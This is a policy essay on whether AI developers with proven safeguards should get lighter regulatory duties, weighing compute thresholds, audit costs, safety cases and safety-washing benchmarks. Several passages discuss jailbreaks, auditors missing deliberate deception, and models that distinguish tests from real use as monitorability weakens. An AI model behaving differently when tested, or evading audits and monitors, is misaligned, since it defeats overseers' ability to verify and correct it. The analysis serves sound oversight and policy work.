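The FDA's finding probably applies to AI developers too. Pellam, the imaginary developer, could have excellent procedures and still release a model whose filters are easy to bypass. A regulator might examine Pellam's security and incident handling once and rely on the result for several models, but it would need new evidence about what each model can do and how well its safeguards work. The EU's exemption for similarly safe models requires the developer to compare the models themselves. The Illinois liability bill has no such requirement, so Pellam could qualify by publishing a safety protocol and following it.

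OSHA's experience suggests that lawmakers should decide in advance when a developer loses its credit. OSHA left that decision to regional officials, who also had yearly targets for recruiting new members. An AI law could instead restore the waived duties automatically after a serious incident, or when testers got past the filters more often than a stated limit, and keep them in place until the developer passed a new assessment. The credit should not depend on how few incidents a developer reports, since that would give Pellam the same reason to hide incidents that some factory managers had.

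Lawmakers also need to ensure that the agency promising lighter oversight has the power to grant it. EPA promised fewer inspections, but the states did most of the inspecting. A federal AI agency would have a similar problem if it offered Pellam relief from the yearly audit that Illinois requires, unless Congress overrode the state law.

Unlike these fields, frontier AI has very few companies. This makes careful screening easier, because a regulator could visit every developer before granting it a credit. But it makes evaluating the policy much harder, because if a regulator randomly split ten developers into two groups of five, one new security chief or careless engineer could decide the result.

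The harms that frontier regulation is meant to prevent are also much rarer than workplace injuries. At two injuries per 100 workers, the 885,000 people at OSHA's member sites would suffer about 17,700 a year, so even a 10 percent drop would be easy to see. Suppose each of ten AI developers has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a credit scheme would halve that chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 37 percent without the scheme and 61 percent with it, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that the scheme worked.

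A regulator would have to measure something more common, such as how often testers get past a model's filters or how quickly a developer notices misuse. These measures are useful, but nobody knows how closely they track the risk of a catastrophe. Even injury rates have this weakness, since the 30 sites where workers died had all joined a program that required low rates. AI models also change faster than factories. A factory can have much the same machinery when OSHA returns after three to five years, but Pellam might have replaced its model several times in that period.

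A regulator could test whether exempting some models from outside evaluation does harm by choosing a few of them at random and evaluating them anyway. Serious problems in several of them would show that the exemption was too generous. Finding no problems would be less informative, because if one exempted model in ten had a serious flaw, ten random checks would miss all the flawed models about a third of the time.

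## Would duties follow risk more closely, and whom would that relieve?

Mitigation credit would match duties to risk more closely only if regulators could estimate fairly precisely how much harm safeguards prevent. Most of the savings would probably go to large developers, because testing a safeguard costs a small firm about as much as a large one, and the large one can spread the cost over more models.

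### What do compute thresholds get wrong?

Training-compute thresholds do not account for safeguards, so a developer can reduce its duties by training a smaller model but not by making an existing one safer. Supporters of mitigation credit conclude that the law burdens the wrong models.

Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a key question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for basic tasks.

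Newsom was concerned with how people use a model, and he did not propose credit for safeguards. A year later he signed SB 53. It has the same 10²⁶ threshold but imposes much lighter duties, which makes such a crude threshold easier to accept.

The threshold now looks cruder than it did in 2024. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that set new performance records, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above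 10²⁶ FLOP, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports.

This supports the claim that compute thresholds sort models badly, but these models have too few duties. Mitigation credit can only remove duties, so it would not address a powerful model that stayed below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to widen the law's coverage first. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic's training is more efficient, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lower threshold would also cover more models that pose little danger, which would strengthen the case for some kind of relief.

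Replacing computation with another technical measure may not help much. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterward. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better on loss than its o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities, 137 to 149. A law that used loss as its trigger would have covered the weaker model first.

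OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A good test of capabilities would identify a powerful model even if it was cheap to train, but it would still treat models with safeguards the same as those without.

### When a model's class depends on its safeguards

Suppose Pellam and Crane, two imaginary developers from earlier examples, train equally capable models with the same amount of computation. Without safeguards, each model would cause 10 units of expected harm a year. Crane adds no safeguards. Pellam says its safeguards stop 90 percent of the harm, which would leave 1 unit.

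A compute threshold puts both models in the same class. If the law put only models with more than 2 units of residual risk in the heavier class, Crane would owe the full set of duties and Pellam would not. Duties would then match risk much better, provided that Pellam is right about its safeguards. If they stop only 50 percent of the harm, 5 units remain, and Pellam's model has escaped the heavier class with two and a half times the permitted risk.

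The general formula is

R = H(1 − e)

where H is the expected harm without safeguards, e is the share that the safeguards stop, and R is the residual risk. With H at 10 and a cutoff of 2, Pellam qualifies if e is at least 80 percent. H is hard to estimate, but since the two models are equally capable, any error in it affects both. The difference in their legal treatment comes entirely from e, which is the least certain number of all and depends on how hard the testers tried to defeat the safeguards.

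The regulator should calculate expected residual risk across the possible values of e rather than use only the most likely one. If it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the safeguards stop 90 percent of the harm and a 30 percent chance that they stop only half, the expected residual risk is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5, or 2.2 units. Pellam narrowly fails, even though its claim is probably true. To pass, it would have to make the regulator at least 75 percent confident in the higher figure.

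The evidence also has to improve as models become more dangerous. If Pellam's next model would cause 100 units of harm without safeguards, the safeguards must stop 98 percent of it, and overestimating e by one percentage point would mean a residual risk of 3 units instead of 2. Filters and account monitoring on a released product also don't reduce the risk from stolen weights or the developer's internal use. If those accounted for 3 of the first model's 10 units, even perfect filters would leave that model above the cutoff.

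The European Commission avoids these difficulties by not counting safeguards when it classifies a model. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside study for the Commission's research center, Vanschoren (2025) suggests considering both general capabilities and results on safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful answers or behaves dangerously. To limit costs, regulators would require the most rigorous safety tests only for models that passed a capability threshold or were meant for high-risk uses.

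Safety benchmarks could add duties as well as remove them, since a model that is mediocre in general may still be good at helping with cyberattacks. But Vanschoren describes these benchmarks as immature and warns that expert attackers may get around safeguards that pass a fixed test. For now, the benchmarks are better suited to flagging possible dangers than to showing that a model is safe.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if the law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. A credit for safeguards would give Pellam a reason to collect evidence that its filters work, but also a reason to stop testing before it found out how they fail.

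### What do the duties cost?

Published cost estimates are rough, and the most relevant one concerns only reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed that developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report regularly to the US government. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines the agency's estimate that this would take up to 15 companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, each would spend an average of 333 hours. That would cost each company about $33,500 a year at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California study that Rinehart also discusses.

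Three trade associations told the agency that its figure was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots, which estimated between 280 and 1,140 hours for the first year. None of these numbers is reliable, but even $815,500 would be about 0.1 percent of Pellam's $800 million in revenue.

Evaluations and audits surely cost more than reports. The three-week delay calculated earlier would cost Pellam $9 million, about eleven times the highest of these estimates.

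Some of the costs are fixed. A company has to write a safety framework, learn the law and set up a way to report incidents whether it has one model or ten. Other costs, such as evaluations and risk summaries, rise with the number of models. Suppose fixed costs are $1.5 million a year and each new model adds $500,000. Pellam, which releases four models a year, would pay $3.5 million, or 0.4 percent of its revenue. Marlow, an imaginary start-up with one model and $20 million in revenue, would pay $2 million, or 10 percent.

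Much of a fixed cost can also come in the first year. The California study estimated that a company would need 120 hours for its first privacy risk assessment and between 15 and 30 percent of that in later years. Those rules cover ordinary businesses, but frontier developers also have to set up new procedures. If Pellam earned a waiver in its second year, it would already have done much of this work. The waiver would save more on a duty that must be repeated in full for every model, such as an outside evaluation.

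### Who would save money?

Careful developers already do much of what the law requires. Leading companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, although *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework.

Suppose a company of a given size must do $4 million of work a year to comply with the law. Ashby, the cautious developer, would have done $3 million of that work anyway, so the law costs it only $1 million. Crane would have done none of it, so the law costs it the full $4 million. A complete waiver would therefore be worth four times as much to Crane as to Ashby, even though only Ashby can qualify for one.

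This weakens the claim that careful developers bear the same regulatory costs as careless ones. Both may spend the same total on safety, but the law causes less of the careful developers' spending. Ashby's complaint is stronger when a duty repeats work without adding information, for example when an outside evaluator repeats tests that another independent team has just completed.

Small firms could spend more proving that their safeguards work than they would save. Suppose regulators waive $300,000 of yearly evaluation costs per model for any developer that proves its filters work, and expert testers charge $500,000 to produce the proof. A developer with one model would lose $200,000 by applying. If regulators accepted one set of tests for all models using the same filters, a developer with four such models would save $1.2 million and come out $700,000 ahead. If each model needed its own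 tests, neither developer would apply.

So a rule meant to lighten regulation could widen the advantage of large developers. The government could reduce that advantage by paying for the tests or by letting a small firm rely on evidence from a larger one. European rules make the second option difficult. To use another firm's model as its safe reference model under the code of practice, Marlow would need access to that model's weights, which a competitor is unlikely to give it.

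Whether small firms need relief depends on where they are. The main duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only above $500 million in revenue, so regulators there would have almost nothing to waive for Marlow. The EU has no revenue minimum, and Marlow would enter the systemic-risk class if it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have to be quite well funded to do that, because such a run takes at least 8.9 million chip-hours on the A100 chip in Heim and Koessler's calculation, or about $9 million of computing if a chip rents for $1 an hour.

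The EU's code of practice makes some allowance for both risk and size. In its opening principles, Samwald and colleagues wrote that scrutiny, and especially the detail of documents and reports, should be proportionate to a model's systemic risks. A company also need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. A developer with strong safeguards could use the proportionality principle to argue for a shorter report, but the principle does not set a fixed reduction.

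The code also allows simpler ways of complying for small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees, and for "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. These companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments. This relief is more useful to Marlow than a credit for safeguards, because Marlow can prove its headcount at almost no cost. But a company with 200 employees can train a dangerous model, and the exemption does not depend on how well the company guards it. Limiting the relief to reporting keeps that risk small.

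The same question has come up in the American debate over lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in November 2026 that this would impose costs that big laboratories could absorb more easily than smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure four days later made that gap look much smaller, since some record-setting models had used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure.

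Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies. He warned in October that Anthropic's draft federal bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. But lawmakers can lower the compute threshold and exempt small companies in the same law, as the states already do for their main duties. If Marlow expected to train larger models later, it would be better off with a 10²⁵ threshold and an exemption below $500 million in revenue than with a 10²⁶ threshold and no exemption.

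### Regulating companies by size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and make the company, rather than the model, the main target of regulation. Their sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and lawmakers could instead count only spending on computation.

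One of their reasons is that training compute has become hard to define. A regulator has to decide, for instance, whether to count the computation that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted from an earlier point. If states answer differently, the law may cover a model in one state but not in a neighboring one. Companies also have an incentive to keep models just under the threshold, and regulators would then have to investigate how companies train their models. The law firm Goodwin notes that California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect even expert updates to fall behind.

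They also argue that many dangers come from the company as a whole. A spy could steal a valuable algorithm, a disgruntled employee could sabotage a security system, or dozens of small models could together do what one large model can. A regulator that examines models one at a time may miss all of these. American law regulates drugs one by one, but it often regulates a bank as a whole because a failure in the bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous.

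A spending trigger would deal with the problem in Kaplan's disclosure. If Anthropic trained every future model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the law would still cover it because it would still spend billions of dollars. Marlow would be exempt without having to prove anything. Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labor law can already treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that this would be easy to notice.

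The main weakness is that a company can build something dangerous for less than $1 billion. Pellam's model is above every compute threshold, but if Pellam spends $600 million a year on research and development, the sample trigger does not cover the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies may not be enough once dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, and say they have no very good answer for the rest. They also mention triggers that combine spending with computation. A law could cover any developer that exceeded either limit, which would include Pellam.

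Company size does not measure safeguards either, so Pellam could not reduce its duties by guarding its model better. A spending threshold might even discourage safety work if the law counted that work as research and development. But a regulator that oversees the company could still give credit for safeguards by inspecting Pellam less often if its security and incident handling were good.

Such relief is safer than a cutoff based on residual risk because a mistake about the safeguards would remove fewer duties. If the regulator waived one inspection and Pellam's safeguards turned out to stop 50 percent of the harm instead of 90 percent, Pellam would still owe evaluations and incident reports. With the 2-unit cutoff, the same mistake would remove all the heavier duties from a model that still caused 5 units of expected harm.

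## Can a regulator tell a working safeguard from a claimed one?

A regulator can tell a working safeguard from a claimed one only up to a point. Outside experts can already test whether a safeguard withstands competent attackers for days or weeks. They cannot yet rule out that the developer has misled them, and their findings may soon be out of date. This evidence is enough to justify small credits that the regulator can withdraw, but not to move a model to a lighter legal class.

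A safeguard can be useful even if it can be broken. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A regulator therefore needs to know how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard, and whether that would stop the people likely to try.

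### From a company's word to experience in use

A company's own statement is the weakest evidence that its safeguard works. If Pellam says that it filters dangerous biology questions, a regulator can hold it to that claim later but learns nothing about how well the filter works.

A company's own tests are more informative, but the results depend on how hard the testers tried. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers disclosed about models from 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described how they drew out their models' full abilities during testing, and the other five did not mention it. Without those details, a regulator cannot tell whether good results mean that the model is safe or that the testers did not try hard enough.

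The EU's code of practice is stricter. Its Appendix 3.3 requires a company to test its safeguards adversarially, for example by trying to jailbreak the model or retrain it to drop its refusals. The company must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more the company relies on a safeguard to judge the risk acceptable, the broader and deeper the tests must be. Testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it.

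The code sets no pass mark for these tests, but it gives the AI Office some means of checking them. Samwald and colleagues require the company's report to include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five samples would show the office what kind of questions the testers asked, but would hardly help it check the failure rate. Outside testers got past Pellam's filters three times in 5,000 attempts, and five random samples would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including one of those failures.

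Outside testers have less reason than the company to go easy on a model, though it matters who pays them. Many get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send requests and read the answers. They can prove that a safeguard fails by breaking it, but if they don't break it, they may just have run out of time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside organizations had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

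With "grey-box" access, testers can also see some of the model's internal workings. With "white-box" access, they can see all of them and retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces the risk of missing or exaggerating a dangerous capability. A tester who knows how Pellam's filter works can look for holes systematically, while a black-box tester has to guess. But the informed tester also learns how to defeat the filter, so a leak would help attackers. Companies can limit this danger with confidentiality agreements, supervised rooms and temporary accounts.

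Charnock and colleagues think black-box access may be enough to evaluate a minor update, while white-box access may suit cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation results. A credit that removes a duty because a safeguard works depends on those results in much the same way.

Once a model is on the market, far more people try to get around its safeguards than any company could hire to test them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behavior that controlled tests miss, although nobody sees everything. A company can collect some of this evidence by paying for reports of jailbreaks or watching public forums. But if Pellam finds few jailbreaks in a year, its safeguards may have worked, few people may have attacked them, or Pellam may have missed attacks that succeeded.

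Investigators can learn a lot from an incident if the developer cooperates. Without that cooperation, an outside regulator typically has only black-box access, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) warns that the regulator's conclusions will be less certain. Samwald and colleagues add that a company may have lost or overwritten the relevant records by the time it learns of a serious incident. As a condition of the credit, a regulator could therefore require Pellam to keep those records and open them to investigators. Experience with a safeguard in use comes too late to justify a credit on the day of release, but it can help a regulator decide whether to renew one.

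### How thorough can an audit be today?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can still miss | Cost | Feasible (as of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access with filters on or off, some private documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
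| Moderate | Months; some model internals, internal records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| High | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
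| Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends limited assurance as a minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At both levels, auditors can find mistakes and sloppiness, but they have to assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At the limited level, they take most of its statements at face value. Only the two higher levels are designed to catch deception.

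A valuable mitigation credit would give companies a strong incentive to cut corners. This is a serious problem because an audit that is good enough when little depends on it may not be good enough when passing is worth $10 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests higher assurance where companies have such incentives.

An accurate audit can also mislead a regulator about a company, because it covers only what the auditors examined at the time. Auditors might find Pellam's public chatbot well protected but never see the version with weaker filters that Pellam supplies to a large customer. Pellam might also relax a filter the week after they leave. The paper therefore recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Any credit based on the findings should lapse at the same time.

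### What a safety case has to argue

A regulator that knows how often testers got past a filter still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. In the post *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute proposes using a safety case to connect the test results to that decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

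*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the knowledge or skill to help cause severe harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and argues that the safeguards keep the danger low. Pellam's model has enough biological knowledge to be dangerous, so Pellam would need a control case.

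Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer. It deals with novices who have less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, its AI assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold. It needs to support four claims:

1. The assistant cannot raise the risk above the threshold except by helping novices in the particular way that the developer studied.
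2. The tests do not overstate the safeguards. The harmful requests must be realistic, the tested safeguards no stronger than the released ones, and the testers more capable than typical novices. The model must also behave in tests as it does in use.
3. The developer will notice rising risk and correct it before it crosses the threshold. The example allows one month.
4. The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective for as long as the assistant is available.

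To estimate the risk, Clymer and colleagues have testers measure how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. They then calculate

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. Safeguards lower p(t) by using up the attacker's time. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without its assistant, and the result has to stay below the threshold.

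For example, suppose an attacker needs 60 answers from Pellam's model. Without safeguards, the attacker could get one a day and finish in 60 days. If Pellam's filters add three days of searching for each answer, the work takes 240 days. If half of all attackers would persist for 60 days but only a tenth would persist for 240, the filters cut the number of completed attempts by 80 percent.

A regulator can challenge each of these figures, which makes a safety case more useful than a general assurance, even when the numbers are uncertain. For example, if the filters add only one day per answer, the work takes 120 days. If 30 percent of attackers would persist that long, the filters prevent only 40 percent of the completed attempts. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that developers who always choose the most cautious figures may raise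 false alarms.

The estimate can also change suddenly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after publication, so a developer that reacted within one month would be in time. But this assumes that attacks take months to prepare. The developer might have no time to react to faster ones, a problem the paper leaves open.

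The claim that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use has become harder to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models now more often distinguish tests from real use. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. These changes probably matter more for safeguards that rely on the model's good behavior or on reading its reasoning than for a separate filter that checks every answer.

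A safety case needs regular updates. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute asks developers to plan for reassessment from the start, and to have third parties either gather the evidence or check it.

### Would careless developers apply too?

Economists use signaling theory to study how people can prove a quality that others cannot see. A signal separates good candidates from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones at least as much as they would gain by sending it. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), the condition is

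C(q) ≥ Δ

where C(q) is what a low-quality sender would have to spend to produce work of quality q, and Δ is how much it would gain if others took it for a high-quality one. AI assistance can make imitation so cheap that both kinds of sender produce the same work, and observers then learn nothing from it. A polished safety framework may already be a weak signal for this reason, since a careless developer can ask an AI model to draft one.

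Crane, the developer with weak safeguards, would ignore a $10 million credit if it had to meet the standard to get it. But if it could get the credit by spending $1 million to tune its filters to a predictable test, it would gain $9 million without making its model much safer.

*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) compares self-grading with outside certification in an online market. When the reward for seeming good is small, bad sellers do not claim to be good, because lying could damage their reputations. Above a certain reward, lying is worth the risk, and self-grading no longer separates good sellers from bad ones. Outside certification can still separate them, but only because the model assumes that bad sellers never obtain a certificate, whereas AI auditors will sometimes make mistakes.

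Suppose auditors pass 30 percent of developers whose safeguards don't work. With a $10 million credit, Crane can expect to gain $3 million by applying (30 percent of $10 million), so it will apply if the audit costs less than that. In general, a developer that knows its safeguards are weak stays away if

k > wS

where k is the cost of applying, w is its chance of passing and S is the value of the credit. With w at 30 percent, a $600,000 audit would deter Crane only if the credit were worth less than $2 million. A $1 million audit would deter it up to about $3.3 million, if the chance of passing stayed the same.

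The government could charge more for applying, but this would put off small developers. It could also penalize applicants that fail. With a $1 million audit and a $10 million credit, a $3 million penalty would leave Crane with an expected loss of $100,000. A developer with effective safeguards and a 90 percent chance of passing would still expect to gain $7.7 million.

This only works if developers know how good their safeguards are. Crane's engineers may believe that their filters work, in which case Crane would apply anyway and pay a penalty for an honest mistake. A careful developer that was less sure of its safeguards might not apply. It would be fairer to reserve large penalties for developers that mislead their auditors.

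### How often would the wrong developers get credit?

Suppose 20 developers apply and 12 have working safeguards. Auditors pass 90 percent of those 12 and 30 percent of the other eight. On average, 10.8 developers with working safeguards and 2.4 without them receive the credit, so about 18 percent of the credited firms lack working safeguards. Giving the credit to every applicant would raise that share to 40 percent.

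If the reward attracts ten more developers with weak safeguards, bringing the total to 18, auditors wrongly pass an average of 5.4 of them, and a third of the credited firms lack working safeguards. The auditors are as accurate as before, but they have more weak applicants to catch. To bring the share of credited firms without working safeguards back to 18 percent, they would have to pass only about 13 percent of weak applicants instead of 30 percent.

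A second audit might help. If another team examined every developer that passed, with the same error rates and independently of the first team, the share would fall to about 14 percent. But if both teams used similar tests, or the models recognized both audits as tests, the second team could pass nearly all the weak developers that the first team had passed.

All these rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because nobody has a list of which safeguards work. A regulator could roughly estimate them by asking a few developers to secretly weaken their safeguards in a test version and counting how often auditors noticed. The estimates might be too optimistic if real weaknesses are harder to find than planted ones.

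### How much credit can the evidence justify?

Supporters can fairly reply that regulators in other fields do not wait for certainty. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power work with "reasonable assurance", which implies high confidence but not proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. If governments act too early, they may entrench ineffective measures, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed.

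This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof before granting any credit. But a government that grants a credit gives up a protection, so it should consider what happens if the evidence is wrong. Suppose waiving a duty adds 10 units of expected harm a year at a firm with weak safeguards and none at a firm with effective ones. If 18 percent of credited firms have weak safeguards, the waiver adds an average of 1.8 units per credited firm. If a third do, it adds about 3.3. A credit with benefits worth 2.5 units per firm would be worthwhile in the first case and harmful in the second.

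The harm from mistakenly crediting weak firms can grow faster than the reward. Doubling the relief might increase the harm at each weak firm from 10 units to 20. If it also attracted enough weak applicants to raise their share of credited firms from 18 percent to a third, the average added harm per credited firm would go from 1.8 units to 6.7, nearly four times as much.

The size of the credit should therefore depend on the evidence. The pairings below are a cautious starting point.

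| Evidence | Credit it could justify |
|---|---|
| A company's statement | None |
| The company's own tests, with methods and samples | Shorter written reports |
| Outside tests with limited access | No repeat evaluation for a slightly changed model |
| Outside tests with deep access, plus a safety case | A full audit every two years instead of every year, with random checks in between |
| Good performance in use | Renewal of an existing credit |

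A lighter legal class or broad protection from lawsuits would need stronger evidence than any of these. A lighter class would remove the duties that could reveal a mistake. If a court has already dismissed a victim's suit because the developer held a certificate, withdrawing the certificate will probably not help the victim.

High-level audits might justify larger credits once they become feasible, but their cost could use up much of a $10 million credit.

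## Would credit encourage safety-washing?

Credit would encourage safety-washing if governments gave it for benchmark scores, promises or membership in a safety program, because a company can have any of these without making its models safer. But credit could discourage safety-washing if developers had to make specific claims to get it, outsiders tested those claims, and a developer caught lying lost more than it had hoped to gain.

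### Capability gains with a safety label

A larger model will often score higher on tests of "safety", even if its developer did no safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this is. They scored 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general capability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the 12 results into one capability score, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (about 71 percent).

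Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other.

| What the benchmark tests (a higher score is safer) | Correlation with capability |
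|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

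Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A higher score on those benchmarks is poor evidence that a developer did anything for safety beyond building a stronger model. The benchmarks can still be useful, since some flaws do disappear as models improve.

Relabeling capability gains as safety progress is harder for the dangers that frontier regulation mainly addresses. A more capable model usually knows more about pathogens, so its developer has to do extra work to get a better score on the weapons benchmark. A credit based on resistance to misuse would therefore be less prone to safety-washing than one based on truthfulness or moral knowledge.

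Even a sensible measure can mix safety with capability. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a share a of the time, the score is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the calibration error, and the second mostly reflects accuracy. A model that assigns 60 percent confidence to its answers and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. An overconfident model gets a better score, 0.10, if it always assigns 100 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation between Brier scores and accuracy. The correlation fell to 20 percent when they used a measure without the second term.

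In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later found similar problems in a larger sample of 53 models and 56 benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. A typical question mentions that a man and a woman go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell, so a model can improve just by reading more carefully. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

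### Promises without proof

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing their models with simulated attacks and protecting the weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept them in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, and two researchers separately answered all of them for each company. The two agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest.

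The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

A score of zero may only mean that a company disclosed nothing, and it may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Some signatories also hardly develop models. Other scores are too generous. The average for watermarking was 92 percent, partly because companies whose models produce no audio or images passed automatically. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so companies could get good publicity at once without ever having to prove that they had kept them.

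Some AI companies make safety commitments that are too vague to break. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. This is a demanding standard for a young industry, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Many companies write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", so outsiders can't tell whether they have kept their word.

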